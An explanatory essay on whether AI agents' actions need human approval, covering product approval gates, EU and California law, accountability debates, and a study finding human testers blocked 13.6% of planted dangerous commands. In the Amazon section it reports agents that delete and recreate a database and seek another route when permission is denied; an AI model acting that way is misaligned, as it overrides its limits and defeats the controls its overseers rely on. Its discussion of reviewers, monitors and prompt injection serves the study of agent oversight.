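# Mandatory Human Approval of AI Actions and the Trust-by-Design Alternatives

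## The dispute over human approval of AI actions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using software tools to take a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but may be unable to take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong person. Partly for this reason, companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral AI give their agents approval gates, where an agent must wait until a person permits a proposed action.

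People disagree about how much safety human approval provides and whether it should be the main safeguard for AI agents. Supporters say a person should approve each consequential action before it happens, because that keeps people in control. Critics say approval slows useful work and protects little, because reviewers stop reading what they approve, and that developers would do better to build safety into the system itself. Hardly anyone on either side wants agents with no safeguards.

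### What happens at an approval gate

Mistral AI's user guide *Safety and approvals* describes a common kind of approval gate, used in Work, its agent for office tasks. Work stops for the user's approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Suppose a user asks Work to check whether engineers have fixed a bug that a customer reported, and to email the customer the answer. Work may first ask a clarifying question, such as which project to look in. It then looks up the bug in Linear, a program that software teams use to track problems. The lookup changes nothing, and the user can authorize read-only functions in advance so that Work doesn't pause at each one. Work then writes the email and waits for approval before sending it.

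The user, now the reviewer, sees which tool the agent is about to use and what it will pass to that tool, in this case the recipient, subject and text of the email. Mistral AI advises users to check all of these. But to find out whether the engineers really fixed the bug, the reviewer would have to open the record of the earlier lookup and compare it with the email.

The reviewer has three options. "Continue" permits this one email, and the agent will stop again before the next. "Always allow" permits the function for the rest of the session, so the agent could send a second email to a different person about a different subject without asking. "Decline" cancels the action, and the agent then either skips the step or asks how to proceed. Work also has a stop button for actions already under way, but Mistral AI does not guarantee that it will stop them. If the action has reached the outside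 system, the user should treat it as done.

Products differ in how much a single approval covers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. Approval for file changes expires when the session ends. OpenAI is stricter about purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a payment system in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card before every purchase, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token only after this confirmation. The token stands in for the card, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

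### In the loop, on the loop and by design

The user who must press "Continue" is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide before the system acts. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. Work combines the two. It stops before sending an email, but on longer tasks it shows its steps in a side panel as it goes, and the user can interrupt but does not approve a plan beforehand.

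Trust by design is the view that safety should come more from limits, checks and records built into the system than from case-by-case approval. The payment token is a small example because it hides the card number from the agent even if the user approves every purchase without looking.

These distinctions are much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At one level, the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At the next, it informs the human in time to stop the action. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch applied the "loop" terms to weapons, distinguishing those that fire only on a human command from those that fire under the supervision of an operator who can override them.

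The idea entered European AI policy through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised the European Commission. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). It made human oversight part of the first of its seven requirements and listed three ways to achieve it. The group defined human in the loop as the capability for "human intervention in every decision cycle", but said that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop meant that people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation. Human in command meant that people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide whether, when and how to use it.

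The guidelines referred to a capability to intervene, which is weaker than a duty to approve, although many people now use "human in the loop" to mean the duty. They also called for more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over a system. Supporters of trust by design are in effect asking for that exchange. The guidelines were voluntary, however, and did not specify how much testing would make up for a missing approval.

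### The case for mandatory approval

The case for human approval begins with irreversible harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains why Operator, a browser-using agent released in January 2025, needed approval for some actions. OpenAI sorted tasks by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse the harm. Buying the wrong pair of shoes is only a nuisance, but OpenAI still wanted a safeguard before the agent completed the purchase. It asked for explicit confirmation of financial transactions, emails and the deletion of calendar events. For some tasks, such as buying and selling stocks, OpenAI considered the risk too great and barred the agent from helping at all. That ban is awkward for defenders of approval, because OpenAI did not rely on human approval where the stakes were highest.

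Agents are also unpredictable, which is perhaps the best reason to require human approval of their actions. Developers can build limits only against failures that someone has anticipated. An agent may misread a request or follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or email to divert the agent from its user's task. A reviewer who notices that an outgoing email is addressed to a stranger can block it without knowing which of these went wrong.

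Human approval also makes it clearer who is accountable. If an agent spends money on its own, the user, the developer and the shop can each blame one of the others, but a payment the user approved can be traced to that person's decision. Finally, approval may increase public trust. People who would not otherwise give an agent access to their email may do so if they have the final say over its actions. Companies seem to believe this. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch page for its personal agents, includes the heading "You're always in control". Other firms are harder to reassure. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Constantin reports that Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking agents.

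Mistral AI comes close to endorsing mandatory human approval, at least for connected tools, where it promises that nothing important happens without the user's sign-off. OpenAI does too for payments, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point.

### The case against it

Critics doubt that human reviewers are paying attention. They point to approval fatigue (the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong). At a modest hypothetical load of 200 requests a day, a reviewer who gives each one 15 seconds spends 50 minutes a day on them. If one of those requests is dangerous, the reviewer has learned from the other 199 to approve. One test of how badly attention suffers in practice involved 1,053 reviewers.

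The more obvious complaint is delay. When Operator appeared, Futurism objected that having to confirm important steps "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts on the user's behalf. How much the delay matters depends a great deal on the task. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes an OpenAI example in which an agent noticed that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. A single stop like that causes almost no trouble. But if an agent works overnight on a task in which each step depends on the last, one unanswered request can hold up all the remaining work.

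The charge of false assurance is more serious, if it is right. A company that counts on its users to catch errors may spend less on preventing them, and may blame the user who approved the action when something goes wrong. A record of approval cannot show that the user understood the request, so the accountability that defenders value may fall on a person who had little real chance to prevent the harm.

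Amazon is among the companies that object to human-in-the-loop approval. OpenAI has moved partly in the same direction with Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a separate agent can now review it in the user's place. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval, while the reviewing agent still catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped". The reviewing agent may therefore miss some of these actions, and the drop in interruptions does not measure safety.

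OpenAI therefore appears on both sides of the dispute, with a check on every purchase and far fewer checks on code. The check on purchases may be temporary, because according to Constantin, OpenAI expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument runs together three questions: whether a person can intervene, whether a person must approve, and whether that approval works.

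A person's ability to intervene depends on whether the system has a working stop button, whether the user can withdraw permissions, and whether anyone can see what the agent is doing early enough to react. A requirement to approve an action comes from rules that a company, an employer or a legislature can set. Either can exist without the other. Once a user of Work has chosen "Always allow" for sending email, nobody has to approve the next message, though the user may still be able to stop it. In the opposite case, a person must approve a command they cannot read, and their approval satisfies the rule even though they have no way of judging the action.

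Whether approval works is a matter of measurement, and it takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer, human or automated, blocks. The false block rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If a share *d* of proposed actions is dangerous, the catch rate is *c* and the false block rate is *f*, then:

- dangerous actions that get through make up *d*(1 − *c*) of all proposals;
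- harmless actions that the reviewer stops make up (1 − *d*)*f*.

In a hypothetical case, if 5 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false block rate of 2% stops 3 of the dangerous actions, lets 2 through, and blocks about 20 harmless ones. Either rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything or a false block rate of zero by approving everything.

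Evidence that reviewers miss dangerous actions is a reason not to rely on approval, but not a reason to remove the stop button. People ought to be able to halt an agent, but that doesn't show that they should approve each of its actions. Defenders of approval need to show that reviewers still catch dangerous actions reliably when requests are frequent. Critics need to show that an alternative works at least as well, including against failures that no designer foresaw.

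### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Programmers who use coding agents already know approval prompts. In autumn 2026, two very large consumer companies released agents that act through people's own accounts. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reports that Muse soon reached the top of Apple's free apps. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that a separate system called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet, lets low-risk tasks through and pauses for the user's approval before anything consequential. Meta thus keeps human approval,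 but software determines which actions need it.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, a figure Reynar attributes to OpenAI. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared using one to delegating to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). At first, individuals could get Dots only on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Most ChatGPT users do not have a dot, but OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so the potential audience is large.

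This means many reviewers will have no training in the work and will answer requests on a phone between other tasks. They will also have less information in some cases. The user who asked Work to email a customer could compare the draft with the instruction, but Dots and Muse also make suggestions that nobody asked for, which leaves the user with no instruction to check them against.

Companies have several alternatives to asking a person to approve every action, and they can combine them. They can make approval requests fewer and clearer. They can require approval only for selected actions, such as payments and deletions. They can set limits in advance through sandboxes, spending caps and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. For example, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted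 ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Companies can also use an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. Or they can let the agent act while they monitor it, make its actions easy to undo, and keep records for a later audit.

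## What laws require and who is responsible

None of the main laws on AI requires a person to approve every action that an AI agent takes. When Mistral AI's Work stops before sending an email, it follows a rule that Mistral AI chose. Legislators have instead singled out particular decisions, such as dismissing a worker or identifying a stranger from camera footage, and for some of these they require only that a person be able to intervene. Most of these rules protect the person affected by the decision, such as a job applicant, whereas an approval gate mostly protects the user whose money or files are at stake.

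### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to a general duty of human oversight. It sorts AI systems by risk, and its oversight rule, Article 14, covers only the high-risk ones. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. The high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit, along with safety components in transport networks and surgical robots. The classification depends largely on the use, so an agent that books holidays is not on the list, but a similar agent would probably be high-risk if a company built it to screen job applicants.

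Article 14 has five paragraphs, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The human overseer is therefore a backstop for a system that should already be reasonably safe. This approach is closer to trust by design than people who cite the Act in favor of approval gates tend to assume.

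Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it (the deployer), or do both. Paragraph 4 has most of the detail. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
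- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Like the expert group's 2019 guidelines, the list calls for abilities but does not impose a duty to approve. The Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to informed decisions about "if, when and how to intervene", and "if" would make little sense in a rule that required approval every time.

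Suppose a company uses an agent to rank 400 job applicants and send rejections to the lowest 350. Under Article 14, the recruiter who oversees the agent must be able to learn where its rankings tend to go wrong, interpret a given ranking, disregard it, and stop the agent before it sends more emails. The article does not require the recruiter to approve the 350 emails.

The stop button is harder to build for an agent than for a system that only produces scores. If the agent is halfway through moving records between databases, stopping it abruptly could leave some records in both places and others in neither. To reach a safe state, the agent might have to finish or reverse the transfer before it stops.

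Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital's reason is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified. The software can still search through faces without their approval. The last sentence of Article 14 also makes a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. In those areas, the two-person requirement does not apply where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

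Critics of Article 14 doubt that people can do what it expects of them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because users who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. The essay overstates its case when it claims that Article 14 doesn't acknowledge such problems, since paragraph 4 names automation bias. But a provider might try to meet that clause with a warning in the manual, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

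### A delay of sixteen months

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

High-risk AI systems now have two compliance dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. The applicant-ranking agent belongs to the first group, and an AI component in a surgical robot would belong to the second.

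Part of the official explanation is that technical standards are late. Standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's broad requirements into specifications, and a provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Without a standard, a provider has to work out for itself what "effectively" means in paragraph 1.

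Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands. People who think Article 14 demands too little could likewise object that the delay does not strengthen it. Raposo seems right, at least about human oversight, because the extra sixteen months will help only if someone uses them to work out what effective oversight consists of.

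### Other laws and proposals

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and in one respect goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's recitals give the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. The company whose agent rejects 350 applicants could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still break Article 22.

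Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. In those cases, a human might get involved only after the decision is made, and only if the person asks.

An employer could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click through the results. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines finalized in 2018, which require human involvement to be meaningful and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited another way around the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.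 The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

California's SB 947 is the clearest recent case of a legislature requiring a human check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7 of 2025, which covered hiring and promotion as well as discipline and dismissal. HR Dive quotes his objection that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also found its restrictions too broad and said it did not directly address misuse. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, returned with SB 947, which California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) describes as a narrower version.

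Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), says the law is meant to ensure that real people review automated employment actions, and quotes him as saying that AI should "not come at the expense of workers and families". Politics may also have played a part. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labor leaders had tied their support for any presidential run to nine AI bills, seven of which succeeded.

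*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the law's two main rules. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and an employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the human must use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The employer may not rely on output that turns out to be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

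If software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for repeated lateness, a manager would have to corroborate the recommendation by looking at the delivery records, not just click "approve". The records might show that a closed road explains most of the delays. If the dismissal goes ahead, the employer must tell the driver that it relied primarily on the software and that a human reviewed the decision. The driver can also get a description of the personal data that the system used.

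This is a better rule than a bare approval requirement because it specifies what the reviewer has to check. But it may be easy to avoid, because the corroboration rule may not apply if a manager claims that the software was one factor among several. A violation may bring a civil penalty of only $500, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. The rules take effect on 1 July 2027.

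Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises companies to first assess an agent's risks and restrict its tools and permissions, and then choose checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions. These checkpoints are mainly for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. The framework also warns about automation bias and advises companies to check periodically whether their human oversight works. Of all these texts, it comes closest to describing the approval gates in products such as Work, and it recommends them for only some actions.

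In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests ahead of their own. An agent under this duty could not steer its user to a more expensive hotel in exchange for a commission. A user approving the booking might never notice the steering, so the duty covers a harm that approval gates handle badly. The registry would vet agents but would not examine each action. Warner released the text in June 2026 as a discussion draft, and it has no legal force.

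| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers human involvement | Before or after the action | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Use of a high-risk system; the overseer chooses whether to intervene | Either | High-risk uses, such as recruitment, exams and credit |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Applies from December 2027 | A biometric match; two people must confirm it | Before anyone acts on the match | Remote biometric identification, with exceptions for police, border and asylum work |
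| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Before, or afterwards on request where an exception applies | Decisions about individuals, such as refusing credit |
| California SB 947 | Signed; applies from July 2027 | Primary reliance on an automated system | Before | Discipline and dismissal |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | A checkpoint that the company chooses | Before | Mainly high-stakes or irreversible actions |
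| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft | No trigger for individual actions; a registry and a fiduciary-like duty instead | Not applicable | Agents that act for consumers |

### Ben Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a duty of human oversight might do harm even if everybody complies with it. He surveyed 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others require human input to be "meaningful".

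Green makes the empirical claim that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He argues that requiring this oversight therefore makes flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can point to the official who makes the final decision to defend an inaccurate risk score it could not otherwise defend. The public then argues about whether there is a human in the loop, when it should be arguing about whether the agency ought to use the score at all.

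Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green calls this institutional oversight because it shifts the main check from the individual who operates the system to the organization that chooses it.

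Under the proposal, the company could not rely on recruiters to check the applicant-ranking agent until someone had tested how well recruiters do this. The company could plant known errors in a sample of rankings and measure how many the recruiters caught, and how many sound rankings they wrongly overturned. If they caught few errors, the company would have to improve the ranking, change the review or give up the system. Article 14 could support such a demand, since it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not specify such a test.

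There are good objections to Green's proposal. He wrote about government bodies, which owe the public an explanation for their decisions, and a public vote seems unsuited to private uses such as having an agent answer email. Reviewers may also concentrate harder in a test than they do after many ordinary shifts, so the test could overstate how well the system works. And an agency that fails the test may go back to officials who decide without any algorithm and make errors of their own.

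I think a weaker form of his core argument holds despite these objections, which is that an organization should not count human review as a safeguard until it has some evidence that the review catches errors.

### Does a click move the blame?

The law can often hold someone responsible for an automated action that nobody approved. This matters because defenders of approval value it partly for showing who is accountable. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most US states have adopted, software can form a contract for a person even if no individual reviewed what the software did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website, without any employee's approval, gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and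 the tribunal rejected this.

The law can therefore hold somebody responsible without an approval click, but a click can change who that is, or at least whom people blame. The record now shows that a named person saw a request and permitted it. If that person is an employee, the employer will usually still have to compensate outsiders for the employee's negligence, but it may discipline the employee. If the person is a consumer using an agent at home, the developer can now argue that the user authorized the action.

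Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer depends on what they could have known and done. A user who approves a payment that clearly shows the wrong recipient has made their own mistake. It would be much harsher to blame a user who approved an email that looked fine but was based on a bug record the agent had misread three steps earlier.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Her term describes human operators who bear the blame for an automated system's failure even though they had only limited control over the system. They protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

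One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put heavy weight on operator error, but the operators made their mistakes while relying on a misleading instrument. An approval prompt can have the same defect if it shows what the agent intends to do but omits the facts that would reveal a mistake.

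The aftermath of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, also fits her description. A self-driving test car that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Federal investigators faulted both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber, for poor safety practices and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly at fault, but the case shows how a person in her position can also end up carrying blame that belongs to a company.

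The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". In money laundering, criminals pass money through a legitimate business to hide where it came from. Similarly, a company can ask a user to approve a risk the company created, so that the risk looks like the user's choice. The charge is fair if a company uses approval prompts instead of testing, but less fair if it has tested its agent thoroughly and asks about a payment because only the user knows whether they want to make it.

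Lawmakers can block liability laundering directly. AB 2575, a bill California's legislature passed in 2026, covers AI tools that advise clinicians on diagnosis and treatment. As Tobey and colleagues describe it, the bill would protect a health worker's choice about whether to override the tool. It would also stop developers and deployers from using that choice as a defense when a patient sues over harm from the tool's output. Under such a rule, a hospital could still have a clinician review the output, but it would gain no legal protection by doing so. That would remove much of the incentive for liability laundering without removing the safety reasons for review.

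### Amazon's alternative: responsibility for deploying an agent

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, would hold people responsible for the decision to deploy an agent. He thinks people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly. His alternative, "accountability end to end", keeps a human owner on record through the whole workflow, including the steps that no human approves. If an agent's own script took down a service, whoever deployed the agent would have to answer for it, even if they never saw the script.

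This depends on giving each agent its own identity. An agent often borrows its user's login, so the activity log shows only that "Eric did this". Amazon's agents have their own identities, so the log shows that "this agent did this on behalf of Eric", The Next Web reports. Investigators can then tell what Brandwine typed from what his agent did, and a company should also be able to cut off the agent's access without locking out its owner. Brandwine says the aim is to make people think about how they deploy AI without making them afraid to use it.

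A person who deploys an agent makes one decision and has time to consider the task and the permissions it needs, whereas a reviewer with 200 requests a day has to decide each one in a hurry. It seems fairer to hold someone responsible for the deployment decision, and they can do more to prevent trouble at that point.

Holding the deployer responsible could still create a moral crumple zone, with the deployer taking the blame instead of the reviewer. An employee may choose the task but have no say over which model the company bought or how the vendor trained it. If a manager told the whole team to use agents, the employee did not freely choose to deploy one either. Amazon also sells AI agents, and a rule that makes deployers responsible is convenient for sellers. The rule would be more persuasive if it assigned responsibility according to control, so that the vendor answered for defects in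 the model and the employer for the permissions it allowed.

The main objection to Brandwine is that accountability after harm does not prevent the harm. A log that correctly identifies the agent and its owner will not restore a deleted database or recall an email full of private medical records. Brandwine's defenders can answer, correctly, that people take more care when they expect to be held responsible, but Brandwine himself points out that agents do not fear losing a job or going to jail. He describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, decide to delete and recreate it, and look for another way to do so if the system denies them permission. The threat of blame can influence such an agent only through its owner, who may not have foreseen this behavior.

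In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that the threat of liability works poorly if the people who cause harm cannot pay for all of it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Safety rules that apply in advance then have the advantage. Suppose an employee with $50,000 in savings deploys an agent that could do $5 million of damage. The employee could pay at most 1% of that loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them far too little reason to be careful. Giving agents separate identities makes it easier to identify whoever is responsible, but it does not increase what they can pay. Holding the employer liable helps more, since a large company can usually pay, but money cannot repair every kind of harm.

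Shavell also argued that liability works better where the regulator knows less about the risk than the person taking it. That is true of many uses of agents, because a legislature cannot tell in advance which of a company's scripts are dangerous, while the engineer who deploys the agent often can. So there is a case for Brandwine's rule as a supplement to preventive measures. Amazon appears to use it that way, since the company also prohibits destructive actions outright and sets a maximum level of privilege for each agent.

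## How often human approvers catch dangerous actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual users. In this mode, an automated reviewer decides whether to approve each action instead of asking the user. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision and reports what appears to be the largest direct test of human approvers so far.

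### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

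The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's case-by-case comparison found that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the automated reviewer had allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that neither did.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
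|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had let either the testers or the automated reviewer block a command, it would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the automated reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, although the 5% figure is based on only 6 catches.

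The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so account for more of the later decisions.

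### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a careless approval and less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it. Both should have made the command easier to catch. The catch rate in ordinary work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, though it would have to be more than six times as high to match the automated reviewer's.

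Each tester saw only one planted dangerous command. The results from 1,053 testers give a good estimate for the group, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but little information about individuals. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven may have read every prompt while the others read none. In the second case, an employer could choose the careful readers as its reviewers.

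More importantly, Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked safe actions in the experiment, so the experiment alone cannot show how much of the automated reviewer's 89% came from blocking too readily.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result, but not very strongly, because users chose their own mode and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

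Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and auto mode lets agents run longer without stopping. The software developer Simon Willison gave an outsider's view the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepts that the automated reviewer is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

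Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite human approvers' catch rate of 13.6%. People might well read a rare request about a live system more carefully than the sixtieth routine prompt of the day.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Critics of human approval often cite another Anthropic finding, that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively. They may do so, but the rate is poor evidence of it if most of the commands are safe, because careful users would approve those too.

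With *d*, *c* and *f* again standing for the share of dangerous actions, the catch rate and the false block rate, a reviewer approves this share of all requests:

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *d*(1 − *c*)

If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who blocked every dangerous action and nothing else would approve 99.99% of requests, while one who caught none would approve 100%. When users reject 3% of requests, most of the actions they reject are therefore probably harmless but unwanted, such as an edit to the wrong file. Users also reject plans much more often than single actions, so they do read some of what an agent shows them.

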